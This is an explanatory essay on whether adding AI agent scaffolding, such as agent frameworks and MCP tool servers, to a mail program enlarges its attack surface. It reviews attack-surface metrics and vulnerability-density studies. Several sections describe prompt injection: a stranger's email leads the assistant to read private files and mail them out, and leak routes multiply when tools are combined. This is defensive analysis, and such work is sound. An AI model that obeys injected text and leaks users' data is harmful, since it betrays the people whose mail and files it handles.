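# Does adding AI scaffolding to software enlarge its exploitable attack surface?

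## What are attack surfaces, vulnerabilities and AI scaffolding?

AI scaffolding is the software around a language model that gives it instructions, memory, data, tools and permission to act. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so other programs have to open files or send messages when its output calls for it. Like all software, those programs can contain errors, and they also connect parts of a system that used to be separate. People disagree about whether they give attackers more to exploit. AI also finds and repairs errors, which leaves attackers less to exploit, and people who argue about the question often mean different things by "attack surface", a term that usually refers to the points where an attacker can get at a system.

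A mail program, for example, fetches and displays messages, stores attachments and sends what the user types. If its vendor adds an assistant that reads messages, searches the user's files and sends replies, the user can type "find the contract Priya asked about and send it to her" and leave the rest to the software. Without tools, a model can only suggest steps for the user to carry out by hand (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

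### What the assistant adds to the mail program

The assistant depends on several layers of new software, though it looks like one feature on the screen. One is the model interface, the code that sends text to the model and receives its output. The text it sends includes the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and any material the request needs, such as Priya's last message. The model often runs on another company's servers, in which case mailbox contents leave the user's machine.

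An agent framework sits above the interface. It is a library or application for building agents, such as LangChain, Langflow or OpenClaw. The framework sends the model the request and a list of tools. If the model's output names a tool, the framework runs that tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop might run three times for Priya's contract, once to read her message, once to search the files and once to send the reply. The framework also stores whatever the assistant should remember between requests.

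Programs called tool servers provide the tools by wrapping a file system, database or web service so that a model can call it. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In MCP terms, the mail program is a host, the connectors inside it are clients, and the programs that offer tools are servers. According to the MCP documentation, a server can run on the user's own computer, where it may open files, or somewhere on the internet. The calls are short. A sample in the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) names a tool, "search", and passes it one argument, "otters". According to the same announcement, the protocol's main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Downloads overstate use, since an automated build may fetch the same kit many times a day, but the standard has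 clearly spread far beyond a few experiments.

Frameworks and tool servers add dependencies, which are packages by other authors that a program needs to run. The file-search server might use a package that extracts text from PDF files, and that package might use another to decompress them. The decompression package then has a dependency depth of two because it is two steps from the server. The mail program's vendor may never have looked at the decompression package.

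The assistant also needs credentials, the keys and tokens that let its tools act as the user. One token lets it read the mailbox, another lets it send mail, and the file-search server has whatever file rights the user gave it. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Since the protocol's July version, clients must check which authorization server a response came from before they redeem a login code, which fixes a flaw that let one server impersonate another.

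With these layers added, the text of a stranger's email still goes to the code that displays messages, but it also goes to a model whose output can start a file search or send a reply. This allows prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction.

### Vulnerabilities and how people count them

A vulnerability is an error in a system that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the file-search server pastes the search term straight into an operating-system command. If the term contains a second command, the operating system will run that too, so anyone who can influence the search term can run programs on the user's computer.

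The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define vulnerabilities more broadly, including conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Under these rules, insecure default settings should normally count. A tool server that accepts connections from the whole network without a password can therefore have a vulnerability even if its code works as intended.

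A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. CVE-2004-2761, for instance, concerns a cryptographic algorithm that advances in computing power made insecure. Software companies, open-source projects and research groups assign CVE numbers under the CVE Program's rules. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one CVE, so a flaw in a popular agent framework produces a single entry however many products embed it. Products that were never publicly available should get no entries, which excludes an assistant that a bank builds for its own staff. Assigners cannot base their decision solely on the type of technology, including whether it is AI. A CVE total therefore counts disclosed flaws in published products, not vulnerable installations or undiscovered flaws.

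A CWE is a category in the standard list of weakness types. The flaw in the file-search server is a "command injection", a type also found in routers and web shops. The list reached 956 weaknesses with version 5.0 in October (CWE, 2026). Old types still dominate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* reported a ranking based on 39,080 CVEs. Cross-site scripting, in which a page runs a script that an attacker has planted in its content, came first, and injection into database queries came second. But Steve Christey Coley, a co-founder of CWE, told MITRE, the non-profit that maintains it, that "every new language, framework, or technology introduces new weaknesses." CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* gathers those that are unique to AI products or common in them. Some catalogued flaws already involve an AI model. For example, one entry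 in GCVE's *CWE 1427* listing describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software projects.

Vulnerability density is the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, based on either known vulnerabilities or an estimate of all of them. Suppose the old mail program has 200,000 lines and 40 known vulnerabilities, a known density of 0.2. The assistant adds 100,000 lines with 10 known vulnerabilities. The known density falls to about 0.17, while the known total rises to 50. The density may have fallen partly because nobody has searched the new code for long.

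A flaw is reachable if the program can run the flawed code on input an attacker can influence. For example, a flaw in how the decompression package handles damaged files is reachable if the assistant opens attachments from strangers, but a stranger can't reach it if the assistant opens only the vendor's own help files.

A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is one with evidence of use in real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known catalogue. Under CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. An attack on a decoy machine counts as exploitation, but scanning for the flaw or demonstrating it in research does not. If attackers used the command injection in the file-search server against real users, CISA could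 list it once it had a CVE number and a fix. An attack on the bank's private assistant would not normally lead to an entry.

### What "attack surface" means

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a standard definition of *attack surface* in its glossary: "the set of points on the boundary of a system", or of one of its elements or an environment, at which attackers can "try to enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" it. Because the definition includes the word "try", a point belongs to the surface whether or not an attempt there would succeed. The definition also covers exits as well as entrances, so the assistant's sending tool meets it in two ways. An attacker might use the tool to cause an effect, such as a false reply, or to extract files.

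People use "attack surface" much more loosely than the glossary defines it. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the phrase for software in 2003. In *Attack Surface Definitions* (2018), Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues examined 644 works that contained it. Of these, 459 (71%) neither defined the phrase nor cited a definition, 86 cited one, and 48 gave their own definitions, all different. The remaining 51 were irrelevant, and excluding them raises the undefined share to 77%. The search ended in mid-2016, so the confusion predates language-model agents.

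Theisen and colleagues drew six themes from the 19 works whose definitions others had cited. "Methods" covers a system's code, data channels and data. "Flows" covers only the paths that data and control take, which depend on the user's permissions. "Features" lists what an attacker could use, such as open ports and running services, so a computer with 50 services has a larger surface than one with 30. "Adversaries" covers every way an attacker could do damage, so an entry point with no feasible attack does not count. "Barriers" covers the defences instead. "Reachable Vulnerabilities" covers only flaws that users can get to, so a system without vulnerabilities has no attack surface under that definition.

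Two engineers who agree on every fact about the mail program can still disagree about whether the assistant enlarges its attack surface, because they may define the term by different themes. Under "Features", the assistant enlarges the surface as soon as it ships, because it adds tools and services. Under "Reachable Vulnerabilities", an assistant without flaws adds nothing, and a release that also repairs old flaws may shrink the surface. The NIST wording defines the surface by exposure, as do formal metrics such as the one in Manadhata and Wing's *Measuring a System's Attack Surface*, which counts an action that outsiders can see even if no known attack has used it. The exploitable surface is the part of the attack surface through which an attacker can do harm in a given deployment.

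### Three quantities that public debate merges

The table below has separate columns for exposed surface, flaws in the code and flaws that attackers use, because each can change without the others. Separating them clears up much of the confusion. The events in the table are invented but not unusual.

| Event | Exposed surface | Flaws present in the code | Flaws attackers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor ships the assistant with 10 new flaws and repairs 30 old ones in the same release | Up | Down by 20 | Unchanged, if attackers used none of the 30 |
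| A company switches off file search and sending | Down | Unchanged | Unchanged or down |
| A researcher publishes 12 flaws in the agent framework | Unchanged | Unchanged, though the known count rises by 12 | Unchanged until someone builds an attack |
| A criminal group begins to use an old flaw in the attachment code | Unchanged | Unchanged | Up by one |

In the first row, a critic can truthfully report that the assistant opened new routes into the mailbox, and the vendor can truthfully report that the program has fewer flaws than before. A user can't tell from either statement whether the new release is safer, because that depends on which flaws remain, whether an attacker's input reaches them, and what the attacker could then do with the assistant's credentials.

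Attackers also use only some of the flaws that are published. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence argued that disclosures are growing much faster than the set of vulnerabilities that attackers use. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security attributed part of the CVE catalogue's growth to more organisations reporting what they find. These are practitioners' judgements, but older figures also show a gap between disclosure and exploitation. CISA's *BOD 22-01* guidance, using data going back to 2019, put the share of known vulnerabilities that attackers had used at under 4%. The true share must be somewhat higher, since some attacks go unseen.

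US government policy now treats exposure and exploitation as separate factors in deciding which flaws to fix first. In June, CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to rank repairs by how exposed the affected machine is, whether the flaw is a known exploited vulnerability, whether attackers can automate its exploitation, and how much control a successful attack gives them. A flaw in the mail assistant's file-search server would therefore rank higher on a machine open to the internet than on one reachable only from a company's internal network, even if both ran the same code.

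### Three ways AI enters software

AI can run as a component inside a program, write the program's code, or search it for flaws. The mail program may well involve all three. The assistant is a component. The vendor's engineers may have used a coding model to write the connector between the mailbox and the agent framework, and they may have run another model over the whole program before release to look for errors.

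An AI component adds to the exposed surface, at least on NIST's definition, whenever it accepts outside input or gains a new tool. Using AI to write code can leave that surface unchanged. If a model writes the connector instead of a person, the connector has the same job and permissions, but the number and kind of flaws in it may differ. Evidence about flaws in generated code therefore cannot show whether adding the assistant was dangerous, and a program written entirely by a model may have no AI running in it.

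An AI tool that searches code for flaws changes what people know about the code. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE Program forum that AI tools now produce substantially more findings in both open and closed software, including unreleased code. If the vendor repairs a flaw before release, it never reaches customers and normally never appears as a CVE. Flaws in released software do reach the CVE catalogue, and the CVE Program has drawn up rules under which frontier AI researchers can assign CVE numbers themselves. If a supplier does not assign its own numbers, the researchers may publish after 72 hours, provided no other authority has acted. The number of flaws in the mail program falls only when the vendor writes a repair, and each user stays exposed until the repair is installed on their machine. In the meantime, an attacker with a similar model can search the same code.

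## How is an attack surface measured, and what does adding an agent do to the measure?

Most methods for measuring an attack surface count the places where data can enter or leave a program and weight each one. The first came from Microsoft, whose engineers wanted to know how much more secure the next version of Windows would be than the one on sale. According to *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003), the academics they consulted had no answer, so Howard devised a score that compares one version with another.

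### Howard's count of Windows features

Howard examined past vulnerabilities and listed 17 features that attackers tend to target, such as open network connections, guest accounts and services that run with full control of the machine. Each feature has a weight, from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. Multiplying the number of instances of each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the Relative Attack Surface Quotient.

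Howard published scores for seven Windows configurations. Six of them form pairs that show the effect of an addition:

| Windows version | Score | Addition | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT 4 | 316.9 | Option Pack, including a web server | 597.9 | +89% |
| Server 2003 | 173.9 | Web server | 188.8 | +9% |
| XP | 189.5 | Firewall | 124.4 | −34% |

The web server barely changed the 2003 score, which Howard credits to the team that had redesigned the server. The score fell by a third when the firewall, also an added component, was on. An added component therefore has no fixed effect on this measure, and much of the effect depends on what the component opens, what it closes and how its makers set it up.

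In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three features to the list and explained why they did not simply count flaws. A count of known bugs misses undiscovered ones and gives equal weight to trivial and disastrous bugs. A count of security bulletins doesn't reflect how a particular machine is set up, such as whether the flawed feature is switched on.

The weights were the method's weakness, because they came from Howard's own knowledge of Windows. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, describe an attempt to repeat the measurement on four versions of Linux. They found no systematic way to choose weights, so they weighted all 14 features equally. They then set out to build a metric that people without Howard's expertise could use.

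### The Manadhata–Wing metric

Their metric starts with the functions that move data into and out of a program. An entry point receives data from outside, and an exit point sends data out. In the mail program, the function that reads an incoming message is a direct entry point. If it passes an attachment to a decompression function, the decompression function is an indirect entry point. A function that writes to a log file is an exit point. The metric also covers channels, such as network connections, and untrusted data items, which are files, cookies or database records that persist between runs and that the program shares with the outside world.

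Each of these items gets a damage potential–effort ratio. Damage potential represents the harm an attacker could do through the item, and effort represents the work needed to get the access rights to use it. A function's damage potential depends on its privileges, and the effort depends on who may call it. Suppose full control of the machine has the value 5, and access without a login has the value 1. A function with full control that anyone can call then has a ratio of 5/1 = 5. If only logged-in users can call it, and a login has the value 3, the ratio drops to 5/3, or about 1.67.

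The last step is to add up the ratios separately for functions, channels and data items. With M, C and I as the sets of functions, channels and data items, the measure is three sums:

⟨ Σ ratio(m) for m in M, Σ ratio(c) for c in C, Σ ratio(d) for d in I ⟩

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) applied this to two IMAP servers, which store mailboxes and deliver messages to people's mail programs. They had about the same amount of relevant code, 33,000 lines for Courier and 34,000 for Cyrus.

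| Dimension | Courier | Cyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 522.00 | 383.60 |
| Channels | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Data items | 72.13 | 66.50 |

Courier has the larger surface in functions and data, and Cyrus in channels, since Cyrus opens an extra connection through which users edit their mail filters. The metric has no rule for combining the three sums. An administrator who worries most about intruders taking over the machine would look at the first row and choose Cyrus. (The factors printed for Courier's functions, 56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3, come to 473.67 and not 522.00, but Courier's sum is the larger one either way.)

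The values behind the ratios are a matter of judgement, and they sometimes determine which system scores higher. Manadhata and colleagues compared two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, while varying the gaps between successive levels of privilege and access. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, Wu-FTPD had the larger function score, 444.6 against 349.7. With a privilege gap of 17 and an access gap of 6, ProFTPD had the larger score, 1785.3 against 1672.1. Courier scored higher than Cyrus under almost every choice of values because it had many more entry and exit points. A ranking is therefore fairly reliable when the counts differ greatly, but may depend on the chosen values when the counts are close.

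### How well the metric has been validated

Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators. Of these, 95% agreed that functions were a suitable dimension of an attack surface, 95% agreed about channels, and 85% agreed about data. Fewer (70%) agreed that the damage potential–effort ratio indicates what attackers will use, and 20% disagreed. The survey was inconclusive on whether a channel's protocol or a data item's type indicates damage potential.

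The same team also studied 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006 and drew 202 observations from them. All 202 mentioned a function, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. The result for functions is expected, since a software flaw has to be in code. More usefully, Microsoft's severity ratings rose with the privileges of the flawed function and fell as the access rights needed to reach it increased, as the metric assumes. But the ratings reflect Microsoft's opinion of how bad an attack would be, not whether one happened.

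In later work that Manadhata and Wing summarise, most security patches to open-source programs such as Firefox and ProFTPD lowered the measured surface. They also cite the Sasser worm, which spread through an interface open to everyone in Windows 2000 and XP. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Server 2003, which the worm did not affect. This is good evidence that closing an entry point can stop an attack, but it is a single case, chosen after the attack. The 2007 paper left comparing scores with real attacks to future work.

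If the attack surface matters, flaws should be more common near it. In 2014, Younis, Malaiya and Ray traced whether an attacker's data could reach each of five known flaws in the Apache web server from an entry point. This demonstrated the tracing method, but five flaws are too few to show a pattern. Munaiah and Meneely used more data in 2016, drawn from the video software FFmpeg and the network analyser Wireshark. They used call graphs, which map which functions call each other, to measure how close each function was to the surface. These measures were linked to past vulnerabilities, with effects from small to large. Part of the link may exist because researchers often start looking for flaws at the entry points.

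Any such test also needs a full list of entry points, and the published lists have large gaps. *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli, 2021) analysed 1,444 vulnerability reports and weakness descriptions and found 254 attack surface components that earlier studies had not listed. Those studies had covered only 6.7% of the components it found at the level of source code. Its vulnerability reports end in 2020, before today's agents. A checklist from that period would not list tool descriptions, for instance, although a model reads them and may follow instructions hidden in them.

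### Is a program with an agent still a similar system?

Manadhata and Wing caution that the size of an attack surface does not indicate how many vulnerabilities the software has. A full risk estimate would multiply each function's ratio by the probability that the function has an exploitable flaw. Because nobody knows those probabilities, Manadhata and Wing set them all to 1, as if every function had such a flaw. Fixing errors in an assistant therefore does not change its score unless the work also removes entry points or restricts access.

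The other caution is to compare only similar systems, meaning versions of one program or programs that do the same job. In principle, a mail program with and without an assistant qualifies, since one is a later version of the other. *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, 2008) scored three successive versions of a component of SAP's business software. The scores rose from 4649.00 to 4687.00 and then 5298.44 as SAP added features. The last increase would have been larger if SAP had not also made a public interface internal. In the paper's example, one entry point contributes 73 if it is public and about 4 if only other SAP components can call it. Their tool can also estimate the effect of a proposed feature before release, which a vendor would want to know about an assistant.

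Manadhata and Wing also prove that the set of potential attacks grows if a new version keeps all the old entry points, exit points, channels and data items and adds at least one, with everything else equal. Every sequence of actions open to an attacker before is still open, and at least one new sequence uses the added part. An assistant that only adds tools therefore enlarges the surface by definition. The theorem does not apply if the vendor removes something in the same release, such as an old plug-in interface that the assistant replaces.

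When an agent only adds parts, the comparison is sound for the direction of the change but much weaker for its size. Manadhata and Wing give the example of a system with 1,000 entry points of ratio 1 and another with a single entry point of ratio 999. The first has the higher score, although most people would consider it safer. They assume that similar systems have comparable ratios, so they do not expect such cases in practice. An agent can easily break that assumption. A tool that runs any command with the user's full rights, and that a stranger's email can trigger, is much closer to the entry point with ratio 999 than anything in the old mail program.

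### The mail assistant's score

Suppose the old mail program has 20 functions that handle messages from strangers and 30 that respond only to the logged-in user. All of them run with the user's own rights, which have the value 3 in the IMAP study. Access without a login has the value 1 and access with a login 3. The function score is then 20 × 3/1 + 30 × 3/3 = 90. (The function counts are invented.)

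The assistant adds 12 functions, including ones that search files and send replies. If only the user's typed requests can trigger them, each has a ratio of 1 and the score rises to 102, an increase of 13%. If a stranger's email can trigger them too, each has a ratio of 3 and the score rises to 126, an increase of 40%, even though the code is the same.

The definitions do not settle which figure is right. An indirect entry point is a function to which the program passes outside data. A model reads the email and writes new text, so on a strict reading the outside data stops at the model and the lower figure applies. But an attacker who can influence the model's output can influence what the tools do, so the higher figure better describes the exposure. The assistant also adds to the other dimensions through connections to the model provider and any remote tool server, and through a stored memory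 where text from an email may persist.

The count has two further problems. Agents can discover tools while they run, so measuring the vendor's code before release misses any tool server that the user connects later. A vendor could also distort the score by putting many functions behind one point, as Howard warned in 2003. Agent developers can do this unintentionally. If they replace ten narrow tools with one that runs any command, the tool count falls by nine, but an attacker who gains control of the agent can do more than before.

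### What a sum misses

The damage an assistant can do often depends on its combination of tools. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email. Neither is malicious, but together they can let the assistant email private files outside the company. A prompt injection can leak data this way only if the assistant reads untrusted text, reads private data and sends something out.

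With two tools for each of these steps, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible leak routes. With three for each there are 27. The number of tools has gone up by half, from 6 to 9, and so would a sum that weights them equally, but there are more than three times as many routes. Other changes give quite different results:

| Assistant | Tools | Leak routes |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools for each step | 6 | 8 |
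| The same, plus one more sending tool | 7 | 12 |
| The same, plus three calculators | 9 | 8 |
| Three tools for each step | 9 | 27 |
| Three for each step, with no sending after untrusted text | 9 | 0 |

In the last row, the assistant has all nine tools but may not send anything once it has read text from an untrusted source. An injected instruction arrives with that text, so the sending tools are blocked before it can take effect. The Manadhata–Wing sum might not change, because the sending functions remain, with the same privileges and access rights.

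The rule also blocks some legitimate sends. The assistant can't send Priya her contract without first reading her message, which came from outside. The vendor could let the user approve such sends, but that reopens the routes whenever a user clicks "yes" without looking. The rule also has to apply to the assistant's memory, or an instruction saved on Monday could trigger a send on Tuesday. It has to cover tools that aren't obviously for sending data, such as a web browser tool, which can leak private data in the address of the page it requests. The metric's definition of an exit point includes this case, because the function passes data to another system.

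A single tool can also supply more than one of the things a leak requires. The tool that opens the mailbox supplies both untrusted text and private data, so an assistant with only that tool and one way of sending data out can leak private data.

### Does the surface grow as a product?

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, claim that an agent's attack surface "grows with the product of the additions rather than their sum". The additions include tools, a memory, credentials and channels to other agents. They support the claim by describing how these parts interact, but give no measurement.

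The number of leak routes is the product of the number of tools at each of the three steps, so it grows with the cube if all three numbers grow together. If only one grows, the increase is linear, and each extra sending tool in the table adds four routes. Calculators add none. The claim is therefore right about routes through tools that an agent can combine freely, but it doesn't hold for additions in general. Entry points, which the standard metrics count, still add up one by one.

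A route is also only a possible way to attack. All 27 may depend on the same step, such as the model obeying an instruction in an email, in which case one good defence at that step would close them all. Because an attacker needs only one open route, going from 8 routes to 27 does not make a successful attack three times as likely.

In the book's own calculation for chains of agents, growth looks slower still. Darapaneni and colleagues suppose that each handover of a task between agents has an 8% chance of granting more authority than the sender had. The chance that the final action exceeds the original authority is then 1 − 0.92^k after k handovers, or 22.1% for three and 48.7% for eight. Adding the chances would give 24% and 64%, so the risk grows more slowly than the number of handovers. If a control at each handover blocks 95% of the excess requests, the figure for eight falls to 3.16%,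 and a final check on the action that catches 90% of the rest reduces it to 0.32%. In this model, the controls affect the risk far more than the length of the chain does. However, the inputs are illustrative, and the model treats the handovers as independent, though one attacker could influence several of them.

### Measures designed for agents

Several proposals from 2026 measure what an agent does, or how its parts connect, instead of counting entry points. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines an unsafe action rate, the share of test scenarios in which the agent takes an action that its policy forbids. If 7 of 100 test emails make the mail assistant send something it should not, the rate is 7%. Unlike a count of functions, this rate reflects the model's behaviour. But it also depends on who wrote the emails, and a more inventive tester would probably get a higher rate.

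The paper also defines privilege-escalation distance. If the system is drawn as a network in which each link means that one part can influence another, the distance is the number of links on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action. In the mail assistant, a stranger's email influences the model and the model influences the sending tool, so the distance is two. If the vendor inserts a check before each send, it becomes three. A longer distance is better, but by default every link counts the same, so a check that stops almost nothing adds as much as a strict one. If the vendor instead adds 20 more sending tools, the distance stays at two. The distance would work best alongside a count, since each reflects changes that the other misses. The paper gives procedures for these measures and a conceptual design for a test harness, but no scores for working agents.

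Acharya and Gupta divide the attack surface of an MCP system into four parts. The tool interface includes the descriptions a model reads and the results it gets back. Transport covers the messages between clients and servers, and the server surface includes each server's code and dependencies. The fourth part, composition, arises when several servers, tools or agents work together. Of the 23 types of attack they list, they assign seven to the tool interface, four to transport, six to servers and six to composition. A team that inspected each server separately could easily miss the composition attacks. The scheme classifies attacks but does not score a given system. Acharya and Gupta say their proposed defences cover 91% of the threats, but that figure is theoretical. Researchers have scanned real tool servers, but mainly for errors in the code.

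*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) reports two related measures for six working systems that use a language model to analyse data, four of them open-source and two commercial. The first is how often each of 14 attack techniques succeeded, which is close to an unsafe action rate for hostile scenarios only. The second, recorded for attacks that hijack the agent, is the "blast radius", the highest of five levels that any unauthorised effect reached. Both measures describe complete agents, and the paper does not compare them with the same software without an agent. Measuring how much the agent itself added would require running the same attacks on one program with the agent switched on and then off.

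## Do larger and more complex programs have more vulnerabilities?

Attack-surface metrics do not show how many flaws a program has. A rough estimate can start from the program's size:

V = d × L

A program's vulnerability density, d, is its number of vulnerabilities, V, divided by its length in thousands of lines, L. *Method to Better Predict Software Vulnerabilities* (2006) reported that Malaiya's group at Colorado State University predicted this density so that developers could prepare for the patches they would need.

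The old mail program has 200,000 lines and 40 known vulnerabilities, or 0.2 per thousand lines. At the same density, the assistant's 100,000 lines would add 20 more. This estimate is good only if density stays the same as a program grows and new code has about the same density as old code.

### What a scaling exponent means

A more general formula, V = c × L^b, allows density to change with size. Here c is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. The table shows the formula's predictions for three values of b when the mail program grows from 200,000 to 300,000 lines.

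| Exponent b | Vulnerabilities after growth | Density after growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 65 | 0.22 |

An exponent above 1 could arise because parts of a program interact. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so the opportunities for two parts to be incompatible grow faster than the code. An exponent below 1 could arise if much of the added code is routine or out of an attacker's reach. The total rises in all three rows. To keep it at 40, the density of the whole program would have to fall by a third.

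The evidence suggests that the exponent relating ordinary defects to component size is 1 or more. According to *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* (2012), the published models of this relationship all show at least linear growth, though they are essentially curves fitted to data. The exponent for vulnerabilities is harder to estimate because they are much rarer than defects.

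### Evidence on size

Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, studied OpenSSL, the most widely used encryption library. For each of four versions released between 2005 and 2015, they counted the net lines of code added and the CVEs introduced. The rate ranged from 0.77 to 1.76 CVEs per thousand net lines added. Together, the four versions introduced 98 CVEs in about 79,700 lines, or 1.2 per thousand.

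The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.8 between lines added and CVEs introduced, which it calls strong. But this rests on only four versions. The paper's own table shows that, in order of lines added, they introduced 12, 33, 25 and 28 CVEs, which gives a correlation of 0.4, not 0.8. A random ordering of four versions would give a correlation of at least 0.4 three times in eight. The version with 33 CVEs introduced Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read servers' private memory. Its disclosure in 2014 drew many researchers to OpenSSL, which may have raised the count.

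The same paper's comparison of four systems covers far more code:

| System | Lines added | CVEs introduced | CVEs per thousand lines | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 58,980 | 70 | 1.19 | 6.5 |
| Mozilla NSS (encryption) | 35,554 | 16 | 0.45 | 4.7 |
| Ubuntu Linux | 3,629,869 | 1,464 | 0.40 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark | 994,607 | 292 | 0.29 | 2.9 |

Ubuntu added 102 times as many lines as NSS and 92 times as many CVEs, which is nearly proportional (an exponent close to 1). OpenSSL and NSS, which do similar work, differ in CVE density by a factor of 2.6. In this small sample, the number of lines explains most of the difference in total CVEs but not the differences in density.

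Heartbleed also led to a natural experiment. Two teams copied OpenSSL and cut the copies down. The OpenBSD project's version, LibreSSL, dropped 22% of the code, and Google's version, BoringSSL, dropped 70%. Blessing and colleagues checked the copies for 59 flaws that were in OpenSSL at the time of the split but were found only later. LibreSSL had lost 15 of them (25%), about what a constant flaw density predicts. BoringSSL had lost 24 (41%), compared with a predicted 70%. The code that Google kept had about twice the flaw density of the original.

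This is the best evidence here that size itself matters, because the flaws disappeared along with the code that contained them. It also shows that some lines matter more than others. Google removed outdated ciphers and protocols that its products did not need. The code it kept may have had more flaws, or researchers may have searched it harder because more people used it. A vendor that deletes an unused feature to make room for an assistant might therefore remove fewer flaws than one would expect from the number of lines deleted.

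GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) examined whether the number of vulnerabilities per line of code changes over time. Analysts ran the same scanner over every recorded change to several thousand popular projects across five years. The number of potential vulnerabilities grew with the number of lines written, and a line from 2020 was as likely to introduce one as a line from 2016. The scanner used static analysis, which flags code that matches risky patterns, so some alerts were false alarms and it missed flaws that match no pattern. The data also predate the spread of AI-written code, which may have a different rate of vulnerabilities per line.

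*Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (2026) compared the number of vulnerabilities in malware projects with an estimate of the effort needed to write them. The number stayed almost flat as effort rose, declining slightly. The effort estimate depends on line counts, which are inflated in heavily disguised code, so some of the "large" projects may contain little real programming. Malware authors may also work differently from software vendors. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an exponent of 1, where vulnerabilities grow in proportion to size, as a law.

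Vulnerability densities also vary widely between studies. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (Wagner, 2010) examined version 6 of Tomcat, a program that runs Java web applications. This version had 24 published vulnerabilities in 151,509 source lines, or 0.16 per thousand lines. Wagner counted only the 11 rated moderate or important, which gives 0.07. Older figures that Wagner cites for releases of Windows and Red Hat Linux range from 0.0022 to 0.0112.

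These systems are roughly a hundred times or more the size of Tomcat, so the gap could mean that density falls with size. Wagner also suggests that Tomcat's density may be higher because outsiders can reach almost every part of it. Density also depends on how flaws and lines are counted. Ubuntu is a Linux system like Red Hat, but its density in the table above is at least 36 times the Red Hat figure. Blessing and colleagues divided by the lines added over five years, while the older figures are the flaws known by 2005 divided by the size of the whole code base. An estimate for the mail assistant based on the average density from one of these studies could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

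### What complexity adds to size

Security experts often call complexity the enemy of security. The usual measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. A function with no branches has one path, and each "if" or loop adds another. In the four-system table, density rises with average complexity. But the densities of the four OpenSSL versions differed by a factor of more than two, even though their average complexity stayed between 6.7 and 6.9.

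Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities*, tested whether complexity predicts vulnerabilities in Firefox and in the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They trained statistical models to flag files that developers later had to repair because of a vulnerability. Using complexity measures, the models flagged 79% of the vulnerable files in one group of Firefox releases and 90% in the kernel. In both cases, 3% of the flagged files were vulnerable. That Firefox group had 10,956 files, of which 100 were vulnerable. The model flagged about 79 of these, along with some 2,700 files that had no known vulnerability.

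Counting lines of code identified vulnerable files about as well as measuring complexity. In Firefox, the line count found 82% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged 28% of the others, compared with 79% and 25% for the complexity model. Complexity models mostly flagged long files, so engineers learned little from them about where flaws were concentrated. Models based on code churn (how often and how much developers have changed a file) did much better. The last row of the table below is calculated from the two rows above it.

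| | Firefox, complexity | Firefox, churn | Kernel, complexity | Kernel, churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all lines in flagged files | 79% | 59% | 85% | 58% |
| Share of all vulnerabilities in flagged files | 84% | 88% | 92% | 85% |
| Density in flagged files relative to the rest | 1.4 times | 5.1 times | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |

Long, complex files thus had a somewhat higher vulnerability density than short, simple ones, which suggests that vulnerabilities increase slightly faster than code size within a program, with an exponent a little above 1. Heavily changed files had a much higher density. This suggests that agent software may also have a high density, because developers are still changing it quickly.

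A later Firefox study, *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?* (Shin and Williams, 2010), combined complexity with churn and past faults. Recall rose to over 90% and precision to 9%. Precision rose mostly because 3% of the files were vulnerable, compared with 0.9% in the earlier Firefox group. In both studies, a flagged file was about three times as likely to be vulnerable as an average one. Models trained on ordinary faults found vulnerabilities about as well as models trained on vulnerabilities, so the two kinds of error seem to occur in much the same places.

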